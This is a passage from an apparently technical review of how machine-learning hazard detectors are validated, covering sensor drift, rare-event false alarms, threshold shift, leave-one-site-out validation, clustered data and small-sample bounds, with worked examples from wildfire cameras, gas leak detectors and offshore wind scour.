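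The table gives average accuracy on the other turbines for an accelerometer at the base of the tower and one at the top. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

| Scour depth | Farm 1, base / top | Farm 2, base / top | Farm 3, base / top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 56.4% / 54.9% | 56.2% / 54.2% | 56.3% / 53.2% |
| 2 m | 65.6% / 61.7% | 63.7% / 60.9% | 64.6% / 59.4% |
| 4 m | 93.4% / 82.5% | 90.4% / 76.9% | 83.4% / 76.1% |
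| 6 m | 99.6% / 98.9% | 97.9% / 96.3% | 97.6% / 91.6% |

The model detected deep scour much more reliably than early scour. Its near-perfect scores at 6 metres mean that it rarely mistook a healthy foundation for a scoured one, so its 56% accuracy at 1 metre implies that it caught only about one in eight cases at that depth. Its training data had included 1-metre scour at other turbines.

The choice of training turbines strongly affected the results. The figures above come from training on the turbine in the shallowest water and loosest soil at each farm. When the researchers trained on turbines in intermediate depths, the model often classified healthy turbines in shallower water as scoured. Training on six turbines instead of three improved accuracy, especially for 2 to 4 metres of scour, which is consistent with the benefit of adding bearings.

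The training data included a turbine from every farm, so these results do not show how the model would perform at a new farm. In a test closer to that case, reported by Abdelhak, Prendergast and colleagues (2026) in *Reply to Reviewers*, a model trained on only one turbine at Farm 1 worked fairly well there but failed completely at the other two farms. The reply also reports that adversarial training gave low to moderate gains over an ordinary classifier trained on the same turbines, and that with one choice of training turbines it made results worse in shallow water.

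In published comments on *Machine Learning Framework for Scour Detection Across Multiple Offshore Wind Farms* (2026), one referee asked whether the simulations included enough of the irregularities of real turbines, such as imbalanced rotors, misaligned sensors and the wakes of neighbouring turbines. Another pointed out that real fleets usually mix several types of turbine. All 33 simulated turbines used the same 5-megawatt design, and the weather data for all three farms came from one buoy in different years, so detecting scour across a real fleet would probably be harder.

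### Drift and differences between sensors

A sensor can change while the machine it monitors stays the same. Chemical sensors age and collect contaminants, which alters both their reading in clean air (the baseline) and their response to gas (the gain). A simple model of a reading is

reading = gain × gas signal + baseline + noise

In its controlled test, the hypothetical leak detector had a gain of 1 and a baseline of 0, with a leak signal of 4 and a threshold of 2. The table shows how drift would change its performance if the site and the leaks stayed the same.

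| Invented state of the sensor | Baseline | Gain | Leaks detected | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 0 | 1 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Baseline has risen | 0.5 | 1 | 99.4% | 6.7% |
| Gain has fallen | 0 | 0.6 | 65.5% | 2.3% |
| Baseline has risen, gain has fallen | 0.5 | 0.6 | 81.6% | 6.7% |
| Baseline and gain have fallen | −0.5 | 0.6 | 46.0% | 0.6% |

An operator can notice a change in baseline by watching the readings in clean air. A loss of gain, or sensitivity, is harder to notice because it appears only when gas is present and causes no extra false alarms. To measure the gain on site, a technician has to expose the sensor to a known concentration of gas.

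Recalibration corrects the scale of the readings but cannot restore lost sensitivity. Dividing the readings by 0.6 brings the average leak signal back to 4, but it also raises the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 1.67. If the operator keeps the false positive rate at 2.3%, the detector still finds only 65.5% of leaks.

A test score reflects months of sensor drift only if the test data include that drift. For example, researchers tested a fire-detector array four months after its last training measurements. Randomly splitting early and late readings between the training and test sets would give the model examples of the drifted sensor during training, the same mistake as splitting segments of one recording between the two sets.

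Two new sensors of the same model can also differ. Suppose the baselines of the invented detectors vary from unit to unit with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaged across many units, the false positive rate rises only from 2.3% to 3.7%, and detection falls only from 97.7% to 96.3%. But a unit whose baseline is 1 too high gives false positives on 15.9% of clean readings, and a unit whose baseline is 1 too low misses 15.9% of leaks. A thousand measurements with one unit would not reveal this variation, just as repeated recordings of one bearing provide little information about another.

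A sensor from another manufacturer may also record different information. The CWRU recordings that Vieira and colleagues used have 12,000 samples a second, so they contain no vibrations above 6,000 Hz. For Paderborn and Ottawa, the team used frequencies up to 10,000 Hz. Wang and colleagues converted all five of their datasets to 25,600 samples a second, but conversion cannot recreate frequencies that were never recorded. If their CWRU data included recordings made at 12,000 samples a second, the upper part of the spectrum would have been empty in those recordings, which may have contributed to the poor score.

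Few hazard studies hold out a sensor for testing. Plants often cannot hold out a bearing because they usually record the sensor's position on the machine rather than which bearing is beside it. Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting the data by sensor in that case, but a sensor also picks up vibrations from neighbouring bearings, so it is safer to hold out a group of nearby sensors or a whole machine.

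When a plant replaces its sensors, it can run the old and new ones side by side for a few weeks. The paired readings show how baseline, gain and frequency range differ under the plant's own conditions, and a technician can use them to adjust the model's inputs before removing the old sensors. If no fault occurs in those weeks, the comparison covers only healthy operation, so the technician still needs a known source, such as a test gas or a calibrated shaker, to check how the new sensors respond to stronger signals.

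## Rare events, false alarms and thresholds

Most hazards are rare at any one place. A plant that runs old and new sensors side by side for a few weeks, for example, may not record a single fault. Developers often make hazards a third or a half of the cases in a test set, because a set collected at the natural rate would hold thousands of uneventful readings for each event. This difference in how often hazards occur, called prevalence shift, can make a warning system useless in the field even if hazards and normal conditions look exactly as they did in the test.

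### Why a balanced test misleads

Take an invented smoke detector that catches 95% of images with smoke and has a false positive rate of 1%. If π is the share of images that contain smoke, the positive predictive value is

PPV = 0.95π / (0.95π + 0.01(1 − π))

Suppose a detector flags 95% of images that contain smoke and 1% of images that don't. In a balanced test, where half the images contain smoke, about 99% of its alarms are real. On a hillside, smoke might appear in one image in 10,000. Out of a million images, the detector would then catch 95 of the 100 with smoke and raise 9,999 false alarms, so about 0.9% of its alarms would be real.

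| Share of images with smoke | Real alarms, false positive rate 1% | Real alarms, false positive rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91.3% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 90.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 48.7% |

The two detectors, with false-positive rates of 1% and 0.01%, look almost the same in the balanced test, but when one image in 10,000 shows the hazard, their positive predictive values differ by a factor of about 50. With a camera that takes one image a minute, the first would raise about 14 false alarms a day and the second about one a week.

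AUROC hides the problem because it compares one event with one non-event at a time, so it does not depend on how many non-events there are. If the invented detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.9975. AUROC also covers every threshold, including many that no operator could use. Raising this detector's threshold until the false positive rate is 0.01% cuts detection to 60%, and if one image in 10,000 shows smoke, only 37% of the alarms are real.

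A precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against the probability of detection, changes with prevalence. The area under it is roughly equal to the prevalence for a detector that guesses at random, so areas from test sets with different prevalence are not directly comparable.

### Wildfire smoke cameras

Cameras on towers and hilltops watch for the first smoke of a wildfire, and weather causes many of their false alarms. In *Fighting Fires from Space*, Agarwal, Gearon and colleagues (2022) write that the developers of SmokeyNet, a detector for cameras in Southern California, reported many false positives from clouds and haze. These occurred even though SmokeyNet compares consecutive frames to detect movement.

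*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) found that two small detectors made similar errors, mistaking fog among trees, mountain clouds and a bedroom lamp for smoke or fire. In several images from hillside cameras, they marked a small spot near the horizon, and the researchers could not tell whether some of these spots were unlabelled distant smoke. Developers can run staged nuisance tests on indoor detectors, but they cannot stage a fog bank, so they need long recordings of ordinary weather to test outdoor ones.

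Images with the smoke accurately outlined are also scarce. Gaba (2025), in *Generative AI for Enhanced Wildfire Detection*, tried to make them by pasting smoke plumes onto smoke-free images from ALERTCalifornia, a statewide camera network. The models had to mark the smoke in each image, and Gaba scored them by intersection over union, the ratio of shared to total area that the landmine tests also used, with 100 as a perfect score.

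Two domain adaptation methods, trained on the synthetic images and unlabelled real ones, averaged only 6.75 and 3.74 on real smoke. A network trained on synthetic images and then fine-tuned on labelled real ones reached 19.24. Gaba suggests that the pasted plumes stood out too sharply from their backgrounds, so the networks found only parts of real plumes. Attempts to make the images more realistic with image generators left visible artefacts. Gaba gives no score for a network trained only on the real images, so it is unclear whether the synthetic ones helped.

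General AI models can attempt to detect smoke without special training on smoke images. Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *AI4Fire*, tested six of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, using 224 camera frames from 17 fires. The researchers set aside 28 smoke-free frames as reference images, leaving 112 frames with smoke and 84 without.

Without a reference image, the models found 51% to 64% of the smoke frames. They did worst about five minutes after the plume first became visible, when they found 25% to 50%. Their false positive rates ranged from 0 to 2.4%. Three models raised no false alarms, one model raised one, and two models raised two each.

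The absence of false alarms in 84 frames is too little evidence that the false positive rate would be tolerable in service. A model with a true false positive rate of 3.5% would still have a 5% chance of raising no false alarms in 84 independent frames, and at one image a minute it would raise about 50 false alarms a day. The frames were also not independent, since each camera sequence supplied three clear frames taken ten minutes apart. If all the frames from one fire gave the same result, the test would amount to 17 trials, and even a model with a true rate of 16% could raise no false alarms.

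The choice of frames matters as much as their number. All 84 clear frames came from the half-hour before a plume appeared. This allows a fair comparison of smoke and no smoke in the same weather, but it samples at most 17 days, all days when a camera could see a fire start. Foggy mornings and weeks of low cloud are probably underrepresented. To support a claimed false-alarm rate of 0.01%, a developer would need about 30,000 independent clear frames without a false alarm. One camera takes that many in three weeks, but they would not be independent because they would all show the same hillside in one spell of weather.

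Zhao and colleagues also gave the models an earlier clear image from the same camera for comparison. Recall rose for all six models, but false positive rates also rose for four of them, to as much as 6%. In the first version of this test, the reference image came 9 to 30 minutes before each clear frame and 44 to 80 minutes before each smoke frame, so elapsed time alone separated the two groups. When the researchers matched the gaps and hid the printed times, the accuracy of a simple detector that measures how much the image has changed fell from 73% to 54%. The AI models' average gain in recall fell only from 8.1 to 6.3 percentage points, so most of it probably did not depend on the difference in elapsed time. Zhao and colleagues state that their scores do not qualify any model for operational use.

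### Repeated frames and human review

Requiring two alarms in a row removes most false alarms that occur at random, but not those caused by lasting conditions such as fog, which can persist for hours. If all false alarms were random, the rule would cut a 1% false positive rate to 0.01%, with a minute's delay. If half of them come from conditions that persist from one frame to the next, the rule removes almost all of the other half, but the camera still raises about seven false alarms a day.

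Software can also group consecutive alarms from the same spot into one alert, so that the operator checks one alert for an hour of fog instead of 60. This reduces the operator's work but does not make the detector better at distinguishing fog from smoke. With grouping, converting a false positive rate per frame into alerts per day also requires knowing how the errors cluster.

Most systems could add a person who checks each alert. Suppose the reviewer accepts 95% of real smoke and rejects 98% of false alarms. For the invented detector, at one smoke image in 10,000, review raises the share of alarms that are real from 0.9% to 31%, but lowers overall detection from 95% to 90%. This assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. Haze that triggers the software may also look like smoke to a person, and a reviewer who sees about 105 false alarms for every real one may start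 to dismiss alerts too quickly.

The work of checking false alarms grows with the number of cameras. Puech, de Moor and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending*, count 699 ALERTCalifornia camera sites. With one camera per site, one image a minute and a 1% false positive rate, the network would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day. Checking each one for 30 seconds would take 84 hours, which would require more than ten people working eight-hour shifts.

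Puech and colleagues estimate that these cameras would have covered 50% of California's 2024 ignitions with a range of 10 kilometres, and 93% with a range of 32 kilometres. They present these figures as upper bounds because the calculation assumes that a camera detects every fire within range. The calculation also leaves out the alerting software, so it doesn't account for false alarms.

Operators could replace such estimates with counts from their own logs, but no operator appears to have published its false-alarm figures for 2025 or 2026. The most useful figures would be each month's alerts per camera per day, before and after human review, and the number of fires the system missed.

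### Why a threshold stops fitting

Many detectors give a score between 0 and 1 that developers treat as the probability of a hazard. That probability depends on the prevalence in the training data. If prevalence changes and nothing else does, the correction multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by a constant:

odds in use = odds in training × [π_use / (1 − π_use)] / [π_train / (1 − π_train)]

A score of 0.99 from a model trained on a balanced data set means odds of 99 to 1. At a site where one case in 10,000 is a hazard, the same score means a probability of about 1%. For an alarm to be right at least half the time, the threshold on the original scale would need to be 0.9999.

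Zhao and colleagues found the reverse problem, too few predicted fires, in a separate test where AI models predicted large Mediterranean fires from weather and vegetation data. Fires made up 34% of the 386 cases because the dataset keeps only about two non-fires for each fire, but the prompt did not give this share. GPT-6 Astra predicted fire in 4% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 6%. When the researchers added a sentence stating the true share, these figures rose to 25% and 17%, but most models ranked the cases about as well as before.

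A forecaster cannot add that sentence in operational use, because nobody knows the next season's fire rate in advance. Corrections of this kind also cannot fix some errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability of exactly zero to 44 cases, of which 6 burned, and multiplying zero by a constant still gives zero.

The best threshold for a wildfire model can shift from one year to another. In *CanadaFireSat*, Porta, Dalsasso and colleagues (2026) trained models on satellite images and weather data from 2016–2021 to predict which 100-metre squares would burn in the next eight days. They validated the models on 2022 and tested them on 2023, Canada's record fire year. The share of squares that burned rose from 11.5% in the validation set to 19.6% in the test set. The threshold with the highest F1 score was about 0.5 in 2022 and clearly lower in 2023.

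Prevalence shift alone would push the threshold in that direction. If the scores had been true probabilities in 2022, a square that scored 0.35 then would have had a 50% chance of burning at the 2023 rate. The choice of non-fires also affected the threshold. Porta and colleagues built a harder test with the same 2023 fires, replacing the non-fires with squares that matched the fires in fire weather, month and land cover. The best threshold on this set moved back towards 0.5, probably because the harder non-fires received higher scores and the threshold had to rise to exclude them.

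The table compares their best model with a simple rule that predicts fire when the Fire Weather Index, a standard measure of dry and windy conditions, is above 6. They chose this threshold using the 2022 data.

| F1 score | 2022 validation | 2023 test | 2023 hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire Weather Index above 6 | 32.7 | 50.3 | 32.7 |
| Best model | 51.1 | 60.3 | 37.4 |

The model's F1 score rose by 9 points in 2023, but F1 rises with prevalence, so the increase does not mean that the model forecast better. A rule that predicts fire everywhere scores 2π/(1 + π), where π is the prevalence. That is 21 for the 2022 set and 33 for the 2023 set, a gain of 12 points with no skill. The model's lead over the weather rule shrank from 18 points to 10, and to 5 on the hard test.

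Its false positives were also concentrated in dangerous weather. When the index was above 20, the models did no better than a rule that predicts fire everywhere.

Porta and colleagues initially sampled two non-fire areas for every fire area, so both 11.5% and 19.6% are higher than the real rate for Canada. Even in 2023, fires burned only about 1.4% of the country over the whole season. A threshold tuned on these samples would therefore give far too many false alarms if an agency applied it to every square in every eight-day period.

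*Operational evaluation of data-driven forest fire forecasting models* (2026) proposes a more realistic check that scores the forecast map for the whole region on every day of the test period, including days without fires. The model that ranked last on the usual test set had the lowest false alarm rate across the region.

A change in the mix of events can cause a threshold to miss its target, even if the number of events stays the same. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds* set its threshold so that the detectors would catch 95% of images with fire or smoke. They caught more than 99% of images with both, but only 91.8% and 91.4% of those with smoke alone. The target held on average because the high detection rate for images with both offset the lower rate for smoke alone. An early-warning camera will mostly record smoke alone, so it would miss more than 8% of such images, rather than the 5% the operator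 expects.

Because events are rare, the share of readings that raise an alarm is almost equal to the false positive rate, so an operator can estimate that rate without labels. The operator can run the detector silently for some weeks and pick the threshold that gives, say, one alert per camera per day. Test burns or a record of past fires are still needed to check how many real fires that threshold would miss. Continually adjusting the threshold to hold alerts at one a day would suppress real alarms in a year with many fires, such as 2023.

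### Events larger than any in the training data

Fires burned 14.01 million hectares in Canada in 2023, compared with an average of about 2 million a year between 1972 and 2015. The Canadian models still worked that year, but this is weak evidence that they can extrapolate. They classified one small square at a time and did not predict the total burned area, which was the quantity that broke the record. A record season can consist largely of squares whose weather and vegetation resemble those of earlier fires.

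A model that predicts a total may be unable to predict a record high. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so its prediction can never exceed the largest outcome in that data. A linear model or a neural network can predict a larger value, but that value depends on how the fitted curve happens to continue beyond the last data point.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, offers a more principled way to continue the curve. For values above a high level u, it approximates the chance of exceeding u by at least a further amount y as

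P(X > u + y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the chance falls as y grows. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). Suppose, for illustration, that a bad fire year burns more than 2 million hectares and that σ is 1.5 million hectares. The chance that a bad year exceeds 14 million hectares then depends almost entirely on ξ.

| ξ | Chance that a bad year exceeds 14 million hectares |
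|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 120 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 25 |

Twenty bad years of data would be too few to separate these cases reliably. The standard error of an estimate of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, which is 0.27 when ξ is 0.2 and n is 20. The formula also assumes a stable climate, but Porta and colleagues point out that climate change is altering the conditions that lead to fires. A forecast of the largest possible fire year would therefore need a very wide range.

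Detecting an extreme event is usually easier than estimating its size, because a larger fire or leak gives a stronger signal. But detection can fail when the signal exceeds what the sensor or the data processing can record. Zhao and colleagues found 67 drone images of fires in which the recorded maximum temperature was exactly 187.424 °C. They could not identify what had cut off the higher values. The dataset built on these images uses 200 °C as its threshold for flaming, so it labels the scenes as smouldering or free of fire, and a model trained on those labels could learn to rate some of the hottest scenes as safe. A developer can look for such a ceiling before training by checking whether many of the highest readings are identical.

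## How validation across sites and periods works

Developers can find the highest value a sensor can record by inspecting the training data, but most kinds of shift appear only when a model runs on data from somewhere else. In validation, developers imitate this by holding out part of the data from training and scoring the model on it. The choice of held-out data determines what the score can predict.

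### What each design tests

| Design | What stays out of training | Claim the score supports | Audited studies with this as a main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Samples picked at random | Performance on more samples from the same places, times and equipment | 48 |
| Spatial block | All samples inside certain map squares | Performance elsewhere in the same area, at about the distance the blocks create | 7 |
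| Held-out time | A whole period | Performance in another period at the same sites | 27 |
| Held-out event | All data from one fire, flood or earthquake | Performance in a new event of a similar kind | 31 |
| Held-out site or region | All data from one building, facility or region | Performance at a new site of a similar kind | 25 |
| Held-out sensor | All data from one instrument or type of instrument | Performance with a new instrument | 2 |

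The last column comes from the November 2026 audit by Farajpoor and Narimani, which covers 137 studies that mostly map or forecast floods and wildfires. The counts add up to more than 137 because a study can have several main tests. The 25 studies in the fifth row held out regions. Random splits were the largest group but not a majority, and 98 studies ran at least one test under changed conditions somewhere in the paper.

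The audit counts designs, so it cannot show how much independent evidence the studies provide. Farajpoor and Narimani point out that when many papers test on the same held-out flood, together they cover only one flood. They also warn about foundation models, which developers pretrain on huge satellite archives before adapting them to one task. Such a model may already have processed images of the "new" site during pretraining, even if the developer held that site out when adapting the model.

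The choice of validation design can change a score more than the choice of model. After the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles in January 2025, inspectors classified 9,883 homes, of which 5,566 had burned down. In *Explainable GeoAI for urban wildfire structure loss*, Farajpoor and Narimani (2026) tried to predict which homes the fire destroyed from pre-fire data on buildings, vegetation and terrain. They compared logistic regression with gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

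| AUROC | Random split | Blocks of 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Neighbouring homes share a street layout, vegetation and exposure to the flames. In a random split, a model can therefore predict that a house burned because it resembles the house next door, whose outcome is in the training data. Gradient boosting benefited from this far more than logistic regression did. A developer who relied on the random split would have chosen gradient boosting for an advantage that vanished in unfamiliar neighbourhoods. Its probabilities were also overconfident in those neighbourhoods, while the logistic model's were about right.

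Block size also affects the AUROC. It was 0.81 with 500-metre blocks, because more test homes lay close to training homes. It was 0.76 with 1-kilometre blocks and 0.77 with 2-kilometre blocks, so the effect of nearby homes had probably faded by 1 kilometre. All the blocks burned in the same fire, under the same wind, so the 0.75 estimates how well the model would work in another part of Pacific Palisades. It is weak evidence of how well the model would work in the next fire in another town.

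### Leave-one-site-out validation, step by step

With data from several sites, a developer can hold out each one in turn. Medical statisticians call this internal-external cross-validation. According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, it is more informative than setting aside one group of sites for good, because every site helps to build the model and every site also tests it. For K sites, the procedure is:

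1. Set aside all the data from one site.
2. On the other K − 1 sites, compare the candidate settings, such as the features, the size of the model and the length of training. Hold out each of these sites in turn and keep the setting with the best average score.
3. Retrain with that setting on all K − 1 sites, and choose the alarm threshold from those sites alone.
4. Score the result once on the site set aside in step 1.
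5. Put that site back, set aside another, and repeat until every site has served as the test.
6. Report all K scores, with their average and spread.
7. Run steps 2 and 3 on all K sites to build the model that goes into use.

Five sites and 20 candidate settings require 506 training runs, which take little compute for a random forest but may take a lot for a large neural network.

Developers are most tempted to shorten step 2, by trying every setting on the held-out sites and reporting the best score. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and chance moves the average score of each by about 2 percentage points, independently of the others. The highest-scoring of the 20 will look about 3.7 points better than it is. Choosing the threshold on the held-out site also inflates the score.

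Tuning only on the training data does not make up for a weak split, however. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Post-Wildfire Debris-Flow Prediction* (2026) tests models that predict debris flows, the torrents of mud and rock that rain can set off on burned slopes. The researchers tuned the models only on training data and divided the data into five parts ten times, which gave 50 test scores. But they balanced the parts by outcome, not by fire, so the scores only measure performance on a random split. The scores also reuse the same observations, so they are not independent.

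Knowledge of the held-out sites can also leak through the people who build the model. *GeoPhysAdapter* (2026), which presents a method for mapping landslides, held out whole landslide events, but its developers had already seen the labels for those events during earlier work on the data. The paper says the result therefore does not count as prospective independent validation. A stronger test would be to freeze the model and evaluate it on landslides that occur afterward.

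*An Integrated Remote Sensing and Machine Learning Framework for Mapping Hazard* (2026) applied the method to four coal power plants in the United States, where metals from coal ash had leached into groundwater. The researchers tried to map the contamination from 65 features, including satellite measurements of vegetation, soil and terrain. They trained six kinds of classifier on 60,000 map squares, each 10 metres wide, from three plants and tested them on 50,000 squares from the fourth. At the fourth plant, the classifiers were no more accurate than always answering "higher hazard", which is right for 75% of the squares.

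The labels may explain part of the failure. The researchers defined "higher hazard" separately for each plant, as everything above the least contaminated quarter of its area. This rule created a concept shift, because the same concentration of metals could count as higher hazard at one plant and lower hazard at another. Repeating the test with one fixed definition for all four plants would show how much of the failure remains.

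The K scores come from K slightly different models, each trained without one site, rather than from the final model. *Approaches for enhancing extrapolability in process-based and data-driven models in hydrology* (2024) treats these models as approximations of one trained on all the data. The approximation is good with 30 sites, but with four, each tested model lacks a quarter of the sites, so the scores may be somewhat too low.

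### Why sites are the sample

Suppose the maker of a leak detector runs 1,000 test releases at each of five sites. If the wind instrument at one site stands in a sheltered corner, the shelter affects all 1,000 tests there. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes the same effect in medicine, where patients from one hospital tend to be more alike than those from different hospitals. Another test at the same site therefore adds less information than a test at a new one.

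The design effect measures the loss. For k sites with m tests each,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective number of tests = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ, the intra-cluster correlation, is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between sites. If ρ is 0, the site makes no difference. If ρ is 1, every test at a site gives the same result. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the formula for planning health studies. With 1,000 tests per site and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is about 51, so the 5,000 releases are worth about 98 independent ones.

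| Sites | Tests per site | Total tests | Effective tests at ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 84 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 98 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 99.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 168 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 345 |

With five sites, the effective number of tests cannot exceed k/ρ, which is 100 here, however many tests the maker runs (k is the number of sites and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation). Ten tests at each of 50 sites give an effective number more than three times as large. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which all the members of a cluster are identical and measuring more than one gives no advantage.

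Even a correlation of ρ = 0.05 means that, for a detector that catches 86% of leaks on average, the detection rate varies between sites with a standard deviation of nearly 8 percentage points. Health researchers publish catalogues of ρ so that others can plan the size of a study. A catalogue for gas leaks, bearings or wildfire smoke would help in the same way, and any study that reports its results site by site provides data for one.

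The same reasoning applies when the cluster is an event. In their test of AI models on wildfire smoke, Zhao and colleagues calculated confidence intervals from the 17 fires rather than the 196 frames they scored. They widened the intervals by 11.5% because there were so few fires, but they do not guarantee that the intervals contain the true value as often as the stated confidence level implies. For two of the six models, the interval for the gain in recall from a reference image included zero.

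Simulations can hide how few independent sites a study has, because researchers can run as many repetitions as they like. *Occupancy Modelling of Biased Landslide Inventories* (2026) simulates how incomplete records distort maps of landslide risk. It reports the results for each earthquake first, because repeated simulations of one earthquake share the same terrain and the same true landslides. In one scenario, its model kept its advantage for the Iburi earthquake in Japan but performed worse than a simpler method for the Gorkha earthquake in Nepal (AUROC 0.78 against 0.82), which more simulations of Iburi could not have shown.

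### The average site and the next site

Suppose the detector's sensitivity at the five sites is 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.70. The average x̄ is 0.864 and the standard deviation s is 0.099. Two different ranges follow from these numbers:

average over all such sites: x̄ ± t · s / √k

next single site: x̄ ± t · s · √(1 + 1/k)

Here t is 2.776, the value for a 95% interval with k − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom. The first formula gives a confidence interval of 0.74 to 0.99. The second gives a prediction interval of 0.56 to 1.16, with the upper end capped at 1 in practice. Adding sites shrinks the confidence interval towards zero width but does not shrink the prediction interval in the same way, because the 1 under the square root represents the real differences between sites.

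A regulator estimating how much gas a whole industry will miss needs the average sensitivity across sites, but the manager of one gas plant needs the prediction interval, because sensitivity at that plant may differ from the average. This calculation gives about a 29% chance that sensitivity at the next site will be below 0.80.

Treating the 5,000 tests as independent would give a confidence interval of 0.854 to 0.874, about a thirteenth as wide as the correct one. The design effect explains the difference in width. The spread between these five sites corresponds to a ρ of about 0.08, so the tests carry about as much information as 60 independent ones.

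Part of the spread may be chance. If each sensitivity rests on only 50 real events, luck alone would produce about a quarter of the variance between the five figures. Random-effects meta-analysis, a method for combining studies, separates the variance due to chance from the true variance between sites, τ². Snell, Ensor and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*, give the prediction interval in that framework as

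μ̂ ± t · √(τ² + SE²)

where μ̂ is the estimated average and SE its standard error. They take t with k − 2 degrees of freedom, which goes back to *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes this as an ad hoc allowance for the uncertainty in τ². With five sites the choice matters, since it lowers the bottom of the interval from 0.56 to 0.52.

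An upper limit of 1.16 is impossible for a sensitivity, and it shows that the bell curve is a poor fit. A site can fall far below an average of 0.864 but cannot rise far above it. The usual remedy is to convert each score to a logit, calculate there and convert back:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Result for the five sites | Original scale | Logit scale |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.864 | 0.884 |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 0.74 to 0.99 | 0.74 to 0.95 |
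| 95% prediction interval, k − 1 degrees of freedom | 0.56 to 1.16 | 0.41 to 0.99 |
| 95% prediction interval, k − 2 degrees of freedom | 0.52 to 1.21 | 0.32 to 0.99 |

The logit interval stays between 0 and 1, and its lower end is much lower. Snell and colleagues tested the scales by simulating 1,000 validation studies of 500,000 patients each, enough to make chance within a study negligible. The true AUROC was often skewed across studies, especially when predictor effects varied a lot, and the logit transformation made its distribution much closer to normal. They did not test sensitivity, but it also cannot exceed 1.

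Five sites are too few to show which scale fits better, so the difference between 0.56 and 0.41 indicates how much uncertainty remains. The logit also fails for a site where the detector caught every event, because the logit of 1 is infinite. In that case, analysts add half an event to both the hits and the misses, or fit a model to the raw counts.

### Two bounds without a bell curve

Some questions can be answered without assuming a shape for the distribution, provided the sites are exchangeable. This means that before the test, nobody has a reason to expect any particular site, tested or new, to do better or worse than another.

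Under that condition, the new site is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all k + 1 sites. The chance that it is worse than every site in the test is therefore

1 / (k + 1)

With five test sites, the next customer of the invented detector has a one in six chance (17%) of a sensitivity below 0.70, the worst test result, if ties are negligible. If the maker then installs the detector at 20 more sites, the chance that at least one does worse than all five test sites is 20/25, or 80%. A test needs 19 sites for its worst result to serve as a 95% lower bound on sensitivity at the next site.

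Statisticians have turned this idea into a general method, conformal prediction, which attaches a range or a set of possible answers to each prediction. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) proves a guarantee for a reading from a group, such as a site, that was absent from the data. The guarantee requires the groups, and the readings within each group, to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change any probabilities. It is an average over the groups that might come next, so the ranges can still be wrong most of the time at a particular site. A later extension, *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026), also relies on exchangeable groups.

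The other bound concerns pass or fail. Suppose the buyer sets a standard in advance, such as a sensitivity of at least 0.80, and the detector meets it at all k sites. If the true share of sites that fail is q, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)ᵏ. The largest q that still leaves this chance at 5% is

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Sites tested, all passed | Failure rate not ruled out, at 95% confidence | Chance that the next site is worse than all of them |
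|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 17% |
| 10 | 26% | 9% |
| 20 | 14% | 5% |
| 29 | 10% | 3% |
| 59 | 5% | 2% |

Five successes out of five are therefore compatible with a system that fails at nearly half of all sites. Bringing the upper bound on the failure rate below 5% takes 59 sites without a failure, and few hazard studies test close to that many. One operator ran a laser methane monitor at 46 sites. If it had met a set standard at all of them, the bound would be about 6%.

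Other industries have long used this calculation. Aerospace companies must show that an inspector finds cracks of a critical size at least 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. According to *Data Points*, published by the standards organisation ASTM, an inspector passes by finding 29 cracks out of 29. One who misses a single crack may get 17 more and passes by finding them all. This second chance lowers the real confidence to nearer 93%, because an inspector whose true rate is exactly 90% has a 4.7% chance of passing in the first round and a further 2.5% chance of passing in the second. A company that adds sites after a disappointing result should account for its second chance in the same way.

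ASTM stresses that the 29 attempts must be independent and involve the same type and size of defect. If a monitor finds 29 out of 29 leaks at one gas plant, this can show that it finds at least 90% of such leaks at that plant, but it has to succeed at 29 plants to show that it works at 90% of plants.

Nuclear engineers call this Wilks' formula. Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*, write it as 1 − γⁿ ≥ β, where n is the number of measurements, γ the share of possible values that the largest measurement must equal or exceed, and β the confidence. For 95% of values with 95% confidence, n must again be at least 59. Germany's nuclear safety institute introduced the formula to the field in the early 1990s for computer simulations of accidents.

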